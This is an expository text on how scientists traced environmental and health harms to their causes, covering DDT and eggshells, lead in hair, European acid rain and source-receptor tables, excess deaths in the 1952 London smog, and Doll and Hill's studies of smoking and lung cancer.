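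Ratcliffe reported in 1967 that the eggshell index for British peregrines had fallen by almost a fifth, starting abruptly in about 1947. DDT had come into general use as an insecticide a year or two earlier. In 1968 Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson found that the eggshells of three declining species of American birds of prey had also begun to thin in 1947, and had become thinner by 19% or more.

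The dates came from the collectors' labels, which were sometimes wrong or even falsified. Collectors also chose attractive eggs and could keep only whole ones. The thinnest shells often broke in the nest, so the collections probably understate the thinning. Shells also lose calcium as the chick grows, so the shell of an egg taken late in incubation weighs less. But none of these biases could create a sudden fall in 1947 unless collectors on both sides of the Atlantic changed their habits that year.

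Many other things changed after the Second World War, so timing alone could not prove that DDT was the cause. Hickey and Anderson also compared herring gull eggs from five states and found thinner shells where the eggs contained more residues of DDT and related chemicals. Later feeding experiments on captive birds produced thin shells. In 1974 David Peakall tested the dried membranes inside old peregrine eggs, which collectors had kept for other reasons, and found DDE, a breakdown product of DDT, in eggs from 1948.

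### Hair in family albums

Hair grows about a centimetre a month, so a lock records several months of lead exposure, and a family may know the day it was cut. In 2026 Ken Smith, Thure Cerling and colleagues at the University of Utah reported measuring lead in Utah residents' hair. They compared recent samples with hair from the same people's childhoods and, in some cases, with locks that ancestors had kept in scrapbooks. Lead levels were about 100 times higher before the environmental regulations of the 1970s than in recent hair.

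Hair also collects lead on its surface from dust, water and cosmetics, and washing does not reliably remove it, so the measurements reflect the lead around a person as well as the lead in their blood. Families who save hair for decades are also not a random sample. Neither problem is likely to produce a hundredfold fall. The share of the fall due to cleaner petrol is less certain, because the smelters near Salt Lake City closed during the same period.

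## Tracing pollution to distant sources: acid rain

Acid rain killed fish in Norwegian and Swedish lakes that had little industry nearby. Isotopes had helped to connect lead in Californian snow with petrol, but the sulphur in rain can't be reliably traced to a country by its properties alone. Scientists had to combine the chemistry of rain with records of winds and fuel use to trace the pollution to foreign chimneys. They also had to show that the lakes had become more acidic and that rain was the cause.

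### From chimney to rain

Coal and oil contain sulphur, which becomes sulphur dioxide when they burn. Furnaces and engines also make nitrogen oxides, mostly from nitrogen and oxygen in the air. Over hours or days, reactions in air and cloud droplets turn these gases into sulphuric and nitric acid. Rain and snow wash out some of the pollution, and the rest settles directly on soil, leaves and water, a process called dry deposition.

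In *Acid Deposition*, a review of research on eastern North America, Schwartz (1989) estimated that these substances stay in the air for one to three days on average. Air typically carries them about 400 kilometres a day, so they travel roughly 400 to 1,200 kilometres.

Chemists express acidity as pH, the negative logarithm (to base 10) of the concentration of hydrogen ions in moles per litre. A drop of one unit means ten times the concentration of hydrogen ions. The Cary Institute's *Acid rain* gives a typical pH of about 5.2 for natural rain, so rain at pH 4.2 is ten times as acidic and rain at pH 3.2 a hundred times.

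pH can mislead because the scale is logarithmic. Halving the acidity of rain raises its pH by only 0.3, and equal amounts of rain at pH 4 and pH 5 mix to give pH 4.26, not 4.5. Ammonia and windblown soil also neutralise some of the acid without removing the sulphur, so researchers who want to trace emissions measure sulphate as well as pH.

### Odén's maps

The English chemist Robert Angus Smith described the chemistry of Manchester's rain in 1852, but for another century most people regarded acid rain as a problem of industrial towns. The evidence that changed that view came from a network whose first stations were set up in 1947 by the Swedish scientist Hans Egnér to find out how much the rain fertilised crops, according to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019). The network spread across Europe in the 1950s, and in 1961 the soil scientist Svante Odén added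 stations in Scandinavia to monitor lakes and rivers.

Odén (1968), in *Nederbördens och luftens försurning* ("The acidification of precipitation and air"), mapped the acidity of each year's rain. In 1958 the rain was below pH 5 only in a limited area over the Netherlands. By 1965 that area had spread over central Europe, and the line marking pH 4.5 had reached southern Sweden. In central Sweden the pH had fallen to about 4.3 by 1967.

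Odén also traced the path the air had taken before individual storms. Air that had crossed southern England, the Low Countries or central Europe brought rain with more acid, sulphur and nitrogen than air straight from the North Atlantic. Pollution from a town just south of a station could produce the same pattern at that station, but not across a whole region.

A survey of 600 lakes in western Scandinavia found that their pH had fallen by an average of 0.4 since 1959, which means they had about 2.5 times as many hydrogen ions. Odén warned that salmon were at risk at pH 5.5.

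Odén announced his findings in a Swedish newspaper in October 1967, under the title "An Insidious Chemical Warfare Among the Nations of Europe". Officials at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly Western industrial countries, were sceptical. Most thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. Grennfelt and colleagues report that the Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents. Odén had good evidence that foreign sulphur reached Sweden, but he could not yet tell how much came from each country.

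### The record at Hubbard Brook

In 1963 ecologists began collecting rain at Hubbard Brook, a forest in the mountains of New Hampshire. The first samples averaged about pH 4.1, nearly 13 times as acidic as rain at pH 5.2. Gene Likens, one of the ecologists, recalled that they knew at once the rain was very acidic, but didn't know why or how widespread the problem was. He, Herbert Bormann and Noye Johnson described it in a 1972 article, *Acid Rain*.

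Measurements at Hubbard Brook showed that rain could be very acidic far from any large city. Sulphate made up about 62% of the negative ions in the rain and nitrate 23%, as one would expect if the acid came mainly from burning fuel. But the rain was already acidic when the record began, so the record could not show when the change had started.

Finding the source required comparisons with other places. According to Schwartz, maps from the mid-1950s had shown slightly more sulphate and nitrate in north-eastern rain, but most scientists attributed them to natural sources. Likens and his colleagues analysed those and later data and found that the north-east stood out from the rest of the country. Since the prevailing winds came from the industrial Midwest, they suggested that much of the acid came from there too. The Asahi Glass Foundation (2003) credits the Hubbard Brook measurements with linking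 acid rain to fossil fuels, though measurements from one station could hardly have shown this alone.

### Building a source-receptor table

From 1972 to 1977, eleven countries worked together on an OECD study of how much sulphur crossed their borders. The Norwegian Institute for Air Research (NILU) coordinated it.

The first step was to inventory emissions. *The LRTAP emission survey* (1974) divided north-west Europe into grid squares half a degree of latitude by one degree of longitude and estimated how much sulphur dioxide each square released in 1973. It included a seasonal component and warned that the figures might be inaccurate.

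The researchers then used weather data to work out back trajectories, the routes air had taken to each measuring station. They calculated a new set for every six hours.

A transport model combined the routes with the inventory. In the model, described in *Long range transport of air pollutants as estimated by a trajectory model* (1975), an imaginary parcel of air picks up sulphur dioxide in proportion to the emissions beneath it. As the parcel travels, some of the gas turns into sulphate and some of the sulphur falls to the ground. For example, if a parcel loses 3% of its sulphur dioxide each hour and passes over no new sources, half is left after about 23 hours, when the air has travelled about 380 kilometres.

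*Organization of long range transport of air pollution monitoring in Europe* (Ottar, 1976) describes how the modellers then checked their results against measurements from about 70 ground stations and from aircraft. They also varied the wind height and the rates of conversion and deposition to see how much the results changed. Agreement with measurements is weaker evidence that the model is right if those rates were chosen to fit the same measurements.

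Finally, the model can follow each country's emissions separately and add up how much lands in each place over a year. The result is a source-receptor table, which participants called a "blame matrix". The invented example below has two emitters, West and East, and two receivers, Northland and Southland. All figures are in thousands of tonnes of sulphur a year.

| Source | Lands in Northland | Lands in Southland | Lands elsewhere | Total emitted |
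|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| West | 60 | 300 | 640 | 1,000 |
| East | 30 | 20 | 150 | 200 |
| Unknown | 10 | 30 | | |
| Total received | 100 | 350 | | |

The Northland column shows that West supplies 60% of Northland's sulphur and East 30%. But only 6% of West's emissions land in Northland, compared with 15% of East's. If deposition falls in proportion to emissions, cutting 100,000 tonnes in East would reduce deposition in Northland by 15,000 tonnes, while the same cut in West would reduce it by only 6,000. The country that contributes the most sulphur is therefore not always the best place to cut a given amount.

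### Britain's share of Norway's sulphur

The OECD's final report concluded in 1977 that emissions from other European countries measurably affected the air in every European country. It estimated that Britain had emitted about 25% of the sulphur deposited in Norway in 1974. Britain's environment minister, Denis Howell, replied that this figure had "very wide margins of error" and that the report did not cover the effects of the sulphur, according to Hansard (1977), the record of Parliament.

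Hansard's *Air pollution* gives the margin as plus or minus 50%. If that means half of the estimate, Britain's true share was between about 12% and 38%. Howell was right that the figure was imprecise, but even the lower end of that range would be a substantial contribution from one country across the North Sea. Another minister accepted the estimate in 1980, with reservations.

The uncertainty came partly from the inventory and partly from the weather. Dry deposition was a particular problem because no instrument could monitor it directly, so researchers estimated it by multiplying the concentration in the air by an assumed settling rate. Schwartz thought dry deposition was about as large as deposition in rain, or larger near the sources. Sulphur also arrived from outside the area the model covered. Nyberg (1976), in *On Transport of Sulphur over the North Atlantic*, analysed precipitation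 collected on weather ships and concluded that considerable amounts were crossing from North America towards Europe.

In 1989, Schwartz doubted that anyone could yet produce credible figures for how much each source in eastern North America contributed to the pollution deposited at a given place. Sources there were so numerous that their plumes overlapped. Even a large nickel smelter at Sudbury, Ontario, had no detectable effect on the monthly average of sulphate in rain. Some scientists used trace metals to identify the region a plume came from, but others disputed how much sulphate could be attributed to that region this way.

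He was far more confident about total deposition, because all the sulphur emitted eventually comes back down. If a whole region halved its emissions, the deposition they caused would also halve, even if nobody could say which chimney had polluted which lake. Responsibility for a gradual loss of human control over AI could be similarly hard to divide among companies, even if the overall loss were clear.

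The European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP) took over the OECD study's stations in 1977 and is still running. It keeps sites away from local pollution sources and compares the participating laboratories' sulphur and nitrogen measurements every year (Tørseth, Aas and colleagues, 2012, *Introduction to the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)*). In 2009 it received data from 127 sites. Each annual set of blame matrices requires 250 year-long simulations, one for each of five pollutants for each of 50 countries or regions (MET Norway, 2019).

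### Had the land acidified the lakes?

A source-receptor table shows where sulphur lands, but not whether it harms a lake. The Norwegian geologist Ivan Rosenqvist argued that changes in land use better explained the acid lakes. As hill farms closed, people grazed and burned the land less, so heather and trees spread. These plants decay into acidic humus, and water draining through it could carry acid into lakes. In Scotland, forestry companies and the state had also planted large areas with conifers, which can make soil more acidic.

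This objection was serious because soils contain far more acid than a year's rain delivers, and forest soils, lakes and streams are often naturally acidic, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's *Natural Acidification Only*. Few lakes had reliable pH measurements from before the 1950s, so most had no direct baseline.

Researchers can estimate a lake's past acidity from diatoms, microscopic algae with patterned silica shells, because different species thrive at different pH. When diatoms die, their shells sink and build up in the mud. Researchers drill a core from the lake bed, date its layers by the decay of radioactive lead-210, and count the shells of each species in each layer.

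To turn those counts into pH, they compare the diatoms in the surface mud of many modern lakes with the measured pH of the water to find the pH each species prefers. A simple estimate for an old layer is the average of those preferences, weighted by how common each species is in the layer. Suppose one species prefers pH 6 and another pH 5. A layer with 70% of the first and 30% of the second indicates pH 5.7, and a later layer with 20% and 80% indicates pH 5.2. Real calculations use many more species and correct for the tendency of averages to cluster near the middle. They are typically accurate to about 0.3 pH units.

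Rick Battarbee, Roger Flower and colleagues at University College London used this method in Galloway, in south-west Scotland, where the rocks do little to neutralise acid. In the Round Loch of Glenhead, pH fell from about 5.5 in the mid-nineteenth century to about 4.7 by around 1980, a sixfold increase in hydrogen ion concentration. This happened even though nobody had planted conifers around the loch, and at Loch Grannoch, where foresters had, the decline began decades before the planting.

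Pollen in the cores gave no sign of the spread of heather that Rosenqvist's explanation required. Soot and metals from burning fuel did increase in the same period. Peat and heath had spread around the Round Loch thousands of years earlier, but the loch's mud from that time showed no comparable fall in pH. Lakes on similar rock in north-west Scotland, where much less acid fell, had acidified little or not at all.

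These results ruled out land use as the general cause of acidification, though it could still make acidification worse. Conifers, for instance, catch more pollution from the air than grass does. Diatoms could not show which country's sulphur had reached a loch, so this evidence complemented the source-receptor tables.

To change the rain without changing the land, scientists at Risdalsheia in Norway built a roof over a small catchment and watered the ground beneath it with clean rain. Sulphate and nitrate in the runoff declined, but natural organic acids kept its pH low. Rosenqvist was therefore right that soils supply some of the acid.

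Claims about damage to forests had weaker support. A Norwegian research programme that ran from 1972 to 1980 helped convince scientists that sulphur from distant sources was acidifying lakes and killing trout and salmon. But Grennfelt and colleagues say it found no significant evidence of damage to Norwegian forests.

### What happened when emissions fell

European governments reported a 73% fall in sulphur dioxide emissions between 1980 and 2009. If the models were broadly right, sulphur far from the sources should have fallen by a similar proportion. Tørseth and colleagues found that sulphate fell by an average of 70% in air and 80% in rain at the stations with long records. Hydrogen ions in rain fell by 74%, a rise of only 0.5 to 0.6 on the logarithmic pH scale. Because the stations' measurements were independent of the governments' emission figures, the agreement supports those figures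 as well as the models.

Sulphur dioxide gas fell by 92%, proportionally more than emissions did. One suggested reason is that the atmosphere could still oxidise as much of the gas as before, so it converted a larger share of what remained. Changes in ammonia may also have made the gas settle faster. A model that assumes a fixed rate for either process will be somewhat wrong after a large cut in emissions, even if it worked well before.

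The cuts were a weaker test of how much each country contributed to the pollution, because many countries reduced emissions over the same years. In Norway, for example, NILU (2017) reported that sulphur deposition had fallen by 75% since 1978–82. But Norway's own sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 79%, from 142,000 tonnes in 1978 to 30,000 in 1997, according to Statistics Norway's *Emissions to air. NOx, NH3 and NMVOC*. Deposition would therefore have fallen by about as much even if all of Norway's sulphur had come from domestic sources. The evidence that some of it came from abroad still depends on the wind trajectories and the transport models.

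Lakes provided another test of the land-use explanation. As sulphate declined, acid-sensitive waters in 11 of 12 regions of Europe and North America showed some chemical recovery, which would be unlikely if farming and forestry had caused the damage. Fish and other wildlife have been slower to return, and Driscoll and Fakharaei report that forest soils have generally been slow to recover too. Decades of acid rain had washed calcium out of those soils, and weathering rock replaces it slowly.

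## Counting deaths: the London smog of 1952

Burning coal and oil released the sulphur that acidified Scandinavian lakes, and the smoke also harmed people who lived nearby. From 5 to 9 December 1952, coal smoke and fog lay over London so thickly that people got lost in streets they knew well. About 4,000 more people than usual died within two weeks. Hardly anyone in London realised this at the time, and the figure came from clerks' weekly counts of registered deaths.

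### Five days of smoke

Cold air settled over London under a layer of warmer air, and there was almost no wind. The City of Westminster's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health* put the boundary between the two layers at 200 to 500 feet above the ground. Smoke could neither rise through the warm layer nor blow away, so it accumulated.

At Golden Lane in the City of London, staff measured smoke each day by drawing air through white filter paper and matching the stain to a scale of shades. During the fog, the readings stayed between 0.61 and 0.64 milligrams per cubic metre. But according to the City of London's *Report of the Medical Officer of Health*, this method underestimated very dark stains. When government scientists measured the light reflected from the same papers, they got 1.0 to 1.1 milligrams, which meant the usual method had missed roughly two-fifths of the smoke.

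According to the London County Council, sulphur dioxide at County Hall rose from 0.09 parts per million on 1 December to 0.22 on 3 December, before the fog formed. The City's medical officer called the concentration during the fog exceptionally high. In *Reassessment of the lethal London fog of 1952*, Bell and Davis (2001) calculated that pollution reached 5 to 19 times the regulatory standards and guidelines that applied when they wrote.

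### Who noticed the deaths

*The Big Smoke* (Berridge and Taylor, 2005) records a meeting of people who remembered the smog. Roy Parker, a student in 1952, had watched his father gasp for breath that weekend without realising that anything unusual was happening. He put this down to fog being common and most of the men in his family having bad chests. There were also no bodies in the street. The newspapers wrote about stranded trains, cancelled sport and the deaths of prize cattle at the Smithfield Show.

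Donald Acheson, then a doctor at the Middlesex Hospital, saw patients struggling to breathe fill every bed, even in the obstetric wards, and the mortuary overflow into a dissecting room. But another participant reported that David Bates, who had also worked in a London hospital, remembered most hospital doctors having little idea of what was going on. Doctors could not tell from a full ward how many people were dying at home.

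Family doctors had even less evidence, because 4,000 extra deaths among Greater London's 8.5 million people came to about one for each practice of 2,000 patients.

Undertakers served far more households than any one doctor. KPBS (2017) quotes an account that they were the first to become alarmed, as coffins ran short. One man at the witness meeting said his father, who polished wood for an undertaker, knew that every winter smog meant overtime. The undertakers could tell that deaths had risen, but not how many more people had died across the city.

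The General Register Office collected the number of deaths registered each week, but the figures took time. On 16 December the health minister told Parliament that he did not yet have the total for the week of the fog, according to Hansard. Three days later *Smoke-Laden Fog* (Nicol, 1952), a Ministry of Health statement for the medical press, gave the total as 4,703, more than double the figure for either of the two weeks before.

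### Calculating the excess

For a chosen period, the formula for excess mortality is:

excess deaths = sum of (observed − expected) for each week

The observed number of deaths comes from the register. The expected number is an estimate of how many people would have died without the event, and analysts have to choose what to base it on.

*Mortality in the London Fog Incident, 1952*, published about ten weeks after the fog by Logan, the Register Office's chief medical statistician, gave the calculation behind the official figure. Greater London registered 2,062 deaths in the week ended 6 December, 4,703 in the next week and 3,138 in the week after that. If the first week's total was normal, the next two weeks had 2,641 and 1,076 excess deaths, or 3,717 in total. Using the average for the same two weeks in the previous five years as the baseline gave 4,075. Logan settled on about 4,000.

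He stopped at 20 December because registrations fell to 2,234 in the following week, close to the level before the fog. But he noted that the Christmas holidays might have delayed some registrations. The minister later gave Parliament figures for a longer period. Hansard's *Hospitals deaths and admissions* records a total of 15,114 for the five weeks to 3 January, 5,989 more than the 9,125 a year earlier.

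The table shows how the total changes with the period and the comparison. The first and fourth results are calculated from the published weekly figures.

| Weeks counted | Basis for expected deaths | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---:|
| Two weeks to 20 December | Week ended 29 November | 4,037 |
| Two weeks to 20 December | Week ended 6 December | 3,717 |
| Two weeks to 20 December | Average of the same weeks, 1947–51 | 4,075 |
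| Four weeks to 3 January | Week ended 6 December | 4,804 |
| Five weeks to 3 January | Same weeks a year earlier | 5,989 |
| December to February | Previous year or years | About 12,000 |

The spike in deaths in the two weeks to 20 December was so large that the choice of comparison hardly matters. It matters more over longer periods, because any error in the expected number recurs every week. The minister's comparison has such an error. The week ended 6 December already had 519 more deaths than a year earlier, although the fog began only on the Friday. Most of those extra deaths probably had other causes, but the 5,989 includes them.

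People can also get the death toll wrong by mistaking a rate for a total. Parker remembered the medical officer for the County of London, the inner part of the city, reporting only 445 excess deaths. That was probably the rate per million inhabitants, which the Medical Officer of Health for Leyton gave as 445. Deaths in the county actually rose by 1,539 in a week.

The death register gave strong evidence that the smoke caused the excess deaths, which the total alone could not show. Deaths rose on the first day of the fog and peaked on the third and fourth, faster than an epidemic normally spreads. In the County of London, weekly deaths from bronchitis rose from 76 to 704 and from coronary disease from 118 to 281, while suicides and deaths in motor accidents did not increase. Cold weather could also have raised deaths, but it affected other places too. In the other large towns of England and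 Wales, with 14 million people between them, deaths rose by only 164 in the week when Greater London's rose by 2,641.

The register also showed that deaths multiplied by 2.8 among people aged 45 to 74 and by 2.7 among those over 75, correcting the idea that the smog killed only the very old. Mudway (2022) likewise emphasises the increase in every group over 45.

### Did influenza cause the later deaths?

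Deaths rose again after Christmas and stayed high through the winter. Bell and Davis reached their total of about 12,000 by counting excess deaths until the end of February. A 1954 Ministry of Health report had attributed no deaths after 20 December to the fog and suggested that influenza explained the later deaths.

Some evidence supported the ministry. The London County Council saw no sign of a true influenza epidemic for most of December, but laboratories isolated the virus in the last week of the month, and it spread through London in January and February. Leyton's medical officer described a widespread outbreak lasting two and a half months. Logan noticed that deaths in the first days of January also rose in the other large towns, where the December fog had killed few people.

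In 2004 Bell and Davis, now with Tony Fletcher, replied by estimating how many people influenza could have killed. Between 21 December and 28 February, Greater London had 8,275 more deaths than in the same period a year earlier. In a London general practice with about 6,000 patients, 6% caught influenza that winter, and over twenty years about 0.2% of the practice's influenza patients died. Applied to 8.6 million people, these rates give:

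8,600,000 × 0.06 × 0.002 ≈ 1,000 deaths

In a vaccine trial, 6.6% of the unvaccinated London volunteers caught influenza, close to the practice's figure. Assuming a higher infection rate, typical of epidemic years, raised the estimate to about 1,400 deaths. For influenza to account for the whole excess, it would have had to infect 24% of Londoners, four times the rate the practice recorded, and kill twice as large a share of them. The practice's highest infection rate, in 1957, was 17%.

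The infection rate seems fairly reliable, but the death rate is less so. At 0.2%, the practice would have expected fewer than one death among its 360 or so influenza patients that winter, so the rate depends on a small number of deaths over many years. Doctors also tend to miss influenza when it kills through another illness. *Indirect Mortality from Influenza* (1890) reported that Paris had certified only 213 influenza deaths during an epidemic in which total deaths were 5,500 above average. Bell, Davis and Fletcher allowed for some such error by doubling both rates, which gave about 4,000 influenza deaths, still less than half of the excess.

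The comparison year may be a bigger problem. The previous winter had no influenza epidemic, and in the week that ended as the fog was forming, London's deaths were already a third higher than a year earlier. If that gap of 519 deaths a week had continued for the ten weeks after 20 December, it would account for about 5,200 of the 8,275 deaths. The gap might not have continued, and pollution may have caused part of it. Still, the size of the later excess depends heavily on what counts as a normal winter.

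Pollution probably caused some of the later deaths. Smoke levels stayed above normal through January, and surviving post-mortem records from one London hospital show twice as many deaths with chronic lung disease that winter as in other years. The smog may also have left people less able to survive influenza. *Modification by Influenza on Health Effects of Air Pollution in Hong Kong* found that influenza changed pollution's effect on deaths and on hospital admissions for respiratory disease. If someone would have survived either the smog or influenza alone, attributing their death to only one of them would be arbitrary. The evidence for about 4,000 deaths by 20 December is strong, but the estimate of 8,000 more could be largely right or several thousand too high.

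### The deaths that a baseline hides

Excess mortality can reveal a sudden increase in deaths but not a constant burden. Suppose ordinary smoke killed 100 Londoners every week of every winter. Those deaths would be in both the observed and the expected number, so subtracting one from the other would remove them. A city with permanently bad air could therefore have thousands of pollution deaths a year without showing any excess mortality.

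Even in London, the spikes in deaths during fogs were only a small part of all deaths. Hanlon's *London Fog* (2018) compared weekly deaths from 1866 to 1965 with the dates of fogs and found that short-term exposure during fogs caused at least one death in 200. According to Dialogue Earth's *The truth about London's killer fog*, long-term exposure to polluted air killed thousands more people each year than acute episodes such as the 1952 smog, but people largely overlooked this at the time. The City of London's medical officer warned that after each disaster people relapse into "toleration of a normal degree of atmospheric pollution".

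### Daily deaths at ordinary pollution levels

Researchers can find a less obvious effect by comparing deaths with small day-to-day changes in pollution. Bell and Davis found that weekly deaths in London were linked to pollution even when they left out the week of the smog. Later researchers applied the same idea to daily deaths over several years, in time-series studies.

Anderson, Ponce de Leon and colleagues (1996), in *Air pollution and daily mortality in London*, analysed deaths from 1987 to 1992. They used Poisson regression, a method for counts that vary by chance. In simplified form, the model is:

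ln(expected deaths) = season + weather + influenza + day of the week + *b* × pollution

The first four terms estimate how many deaths to expect on a day of that kind, and *b* measures how much pollution adds to that number. If *b* were 0.001 for each microgram per cubic metre, an increase of 10 micrograms would raise expected deaths by about 1%. Anderson and colleagues found that daily deaths rose with black smoke and with ozone, which is harmful to breathe.

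An effect this small can't be seen on any one day. In a city with 150 deaths a day, a 1% increase is 1.5 deaths, while the daily count varies by about 12 from chance alone. But if researchers compare 1,000 more polluted days with 1,000 cleaner ones, the difference between the two averages is uncertain by only about 0.55 deaths a day, so an increase of 1.5 would be detectable.

Such studies are now much larger. *Particulate matter air pollution*, a review from September 2025, describes an international study of more than 600 cities that linked fine particles to total, cardiovascular and respiratory deaths. Researchers also have better ways to separate causes of death that coincide in winter. To study the high death toll in Milan in 2016–17, Murtas and Russo (2019) used a case-crossover design, which compares conditions on the day a person died with those on other days close by. Age, smoking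 habits and long-standing illness barely change over so short a time, so they cannot explain why the person died on that day rather than another.

Time-series studies cannot show how much life each victim lost. If pollution killed only people who were about to die anyway, a rise in deaths would soon be followed by a fall. *Are passive smoking, air pollution and obesity a greater mortality risk* cites a British committee's assumption that people who die after short pollution episodes lose two to six months of life on average, though many may lose only a few days. Time-series studies also miss harm that builds up over years, because they compare one day with another in the same city.

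### Comparing whole cities

To measure that long-term harm, researchers needed to compare people who breathed different air for years. Douglas Dockery and colleagues did this in the Harvard Six Cities study, published in 1993. It was a cohort study, which records people's exposure first and then follows them to see who dies. The researchers followed 8,111 adults in six cities in the eastern and midwestern United States for 14 to 16 years, and adjusted for smoking, age, sex, education, body weight and exposure to pollutants at work.

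After these adjustments, the death rate in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, was 26% higher than in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin (95% confidence interval: 8% to 47%). No one could have found this difference from Steubenville's death records alone, because a permanently higher rate would have looked normal there.

The study's main weakness was that it had thousands of people but only six levels of city air. Any other difference between the cities that rose or fell with pollution could have produced part of the result if the adjustments missed it. Comparing people across many more places reduces this risk. *Historic air pollution exposure and long-term mortality risks in England and Wales* (Hansell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2016) estimated past pollution at the homes of 367,658 people. Those exposed to more smoke in 1971 were still slightly more likely to die decades later,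 after the smoke had cleared.

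## Following people over time: smoking and lung cancer

Decades before researchers followed the residents of polluted cities, they used cohort studies to find out why so many people were dying of lung cancer. Recorded deaths from the disease in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. The national death register showed the increase but not its cause. According to *Cigarettes and Cancer* (1950), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, people had variously blamed tarred roads, exhaust gases, respiratory infections, certain occupations and smoking.

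Doctors had also become better at recognising lung cancer, and some specialists thought this explained most of the rise. The physician Richard Doll and the statistician Austin Bradford Hill disagreed, citing evidence in *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) that recorded deaths had risen as fast in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. An ageing population could not explain the rise either, because the age-adjusted death rate among men rose from 1.1 per 100,000 in 1901–20 to 10.6 in 1936–39.

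Cars, tarred roads and cigarettes had all spread in the same decades, so the timing did not identify the cause. Men had much higher rates of lung cancer than women and smoked far more, but *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (2020) notes that men were also more exposed to car exhaust. A doctor would have learned little from noticing that most male lung cancer patients smoked, because about 80% of British men smoked in 1950, according to *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist* (Kinlen, 2005).

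### Comparing patients in 1950

Two large case-control studies appeared in 1950. A case-control study starts with people who have a disease and compares their past with that of similar people who don't. In the United States, Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham found that 1.3% of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with an estimated 14.6% of other male hospital patients of similar age.

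Doll and Hill's interviewers questioned 709 lung cancer patients, mostly men, in London hospitals. For each one they also questioned a patient without cancer, of the same sex and age group and usually in the same hospital. They counted anyone who had ever smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year as a smoker. Among the men, 2 of the 649 with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the 649 controls. The usual way to summarise such figures is an odds ratio:

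(647 ÷ 2) ÷ (622 ÷ 27) ≈ 14

For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to how many times more likely smokers are to develop it than non-smokers, provided the controls smoked about as much as the population the patients came from. This ratio of 14 depends heavily on two men, the only non-smokers among the lung cancer patients. If there had been four, the ratio would have been 7. The amounts people smoked gave firmer evidence. Among the men who smoked, 26% of the lung cancer patients had smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of the controls.

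The main worry was recall bias, which arises when illness affects what people remember or report. Patients with chest disease might have exaggerated how much they had smoked. The interviewers might also have pressed them harder, since they nearly always knew where a patient's cancer was. Doll and Hill tested for both problems using 209 people whom the interviewers had wrongly believed to have lung cancer when questioning them. If the interviewers' beliefs had shaped the answers, these people should have looked like heavy smokers. But 35 of them were non-smokers, close to the 37 or so expected from the habits of other patients of the same age and sex.

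Selection bias, in which the people in a study differ from those they are supposed to represent, was harder to exclude. The interviewers missed 408 of the 2,140 cancer patients they should have seen, mostly because the patients had gone home, were too ill or had died. The controls were also hospital patients, and later research linked smoking to many of the diseases that put people in hospital. The controls therefore probably smoked more than the general population, which would have made the difference in smoking between the groups look too small.

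Lung cancer patients were also slightly less likely than the controls to say that they inhaled, which was puzzling. Doll and Hill still concluded that smoking was an important cause of lung cancer. But critics argued that any study that began with the sick and looked backwards was open to unavoidable bias, according to *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a 1959 statement by US Surgeon General Leroy Burney.

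### The British doctors study

A cohort study avoids recall bias because people answer its questions years before a diagnosis could influence their answers. The researchers also know how many people they are following, so they can calculate death rates, which a case-control study cannot provide on its own.

At the end of October 1951, Doll and Hill posted a short questionnaire to Britain's doctors. *Tobacco smoking and the risk of Parkinson disease*, a much later study of the same people, reports that Doll and Hill contacted 59,600 doctors and about two-thirds replied. Burney puts the number in the study at 40,701. Most were men, and the main results are for men.

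Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004) explain in *Mortality in relation to smoking* why they studied doctors. The researchers hoped doctors would take the trouble to describe their smoking accurately. More importantly, doctors had to stay on the medical register to practise, so they were easy to trace. They also had good medical care, which made the cause of death on their certificates more reliable. The researchers found deaths through state records and personal inquiries. For the first twenty years they also inquired further whenever a certificate mentioned lung cancer, but this rarely changed the certified cause.

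The first report, *The Mortality of Doctors in Relation to Their Smoking Habits* (Doll and Hill, 1954), appeared less than three years after the questionnaire and confirmed that smokers had more lung cancer. *Lung Cancer and Other Causes of Death in Relation to Smoking* (Doll and Hill, 1956) gave fuller results after the study had run for about four and a half years. By then, 1,714 of the men aged 35 or over had died, 84 of them from lung cancer. The first two columns below give the death rates Burney reports, and the others are calculated from those rates.

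| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Relative risk | Extra deaths per 100,000 a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Non-smokers | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Light smokers | 47 | 7 | 40 |
| Moderate smokers | 86 | 12 | 79 |
| Heavy smokers (more than 25 cigarettes a day) | 166 | 24 | 159 |

Car fumes and tarred roads could not easily explain these differences, because doctors who smoked breathed much the same outdoor air as doctors who didn't. Britain's Medical Research Council acknowledged in 1957 that air pollution might still have caused some of the deaths.

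The rate for non-smokers is much less certain than the others. Only about 5,900 of the men (17%) had never smoked. Their rate of 7 per 100,000 implies no more than about two deaths in four and a half years, so one death more or fewer would have substantially changed every relative risk in the table. The rise in the death rate from light to heavy smokers is better evidence because it does not depend on the non-smokers.

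### Relative and absolute risk

Relative risk is the death rate among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. For heavy smokers in the table, it is 166 ÷ 7, or about 24. Absolute risk is the death rate itself, which for heavy smokers was 166 lung cancer deaths a year per 100,000 people, or about 1 in 600. Subtracting the non-smokers' rate leaves 159 extra deaths a year for every 100,000 heavy smokers.

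A cause can have a very high relative risk for one disease and still kill more people through another. Lung cancer was very rare among non-smokers, so even a 24-fold increase added only 159 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Heart disease is common even among non-smokers. If it killed 400 of every 100,000 non-smokers a year (an assumed figure), a relative risk of only 1.5 would add 200 deaths.

The actual results followed this pattern. Over fifty years, lung cancer and chronic obstructive lung disease together made up a quarter of the excess deaths among the doctors who smoked, according to Doll and colleagues. Ischaemic heart disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply, made up another quarter, so it caused more excess deaths than lung cancer alone. But the relative risk was smaller for heart disease, and a confounder can more easily produce a small relative risk,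 so the case against smoking was more convincing for lung cancer.

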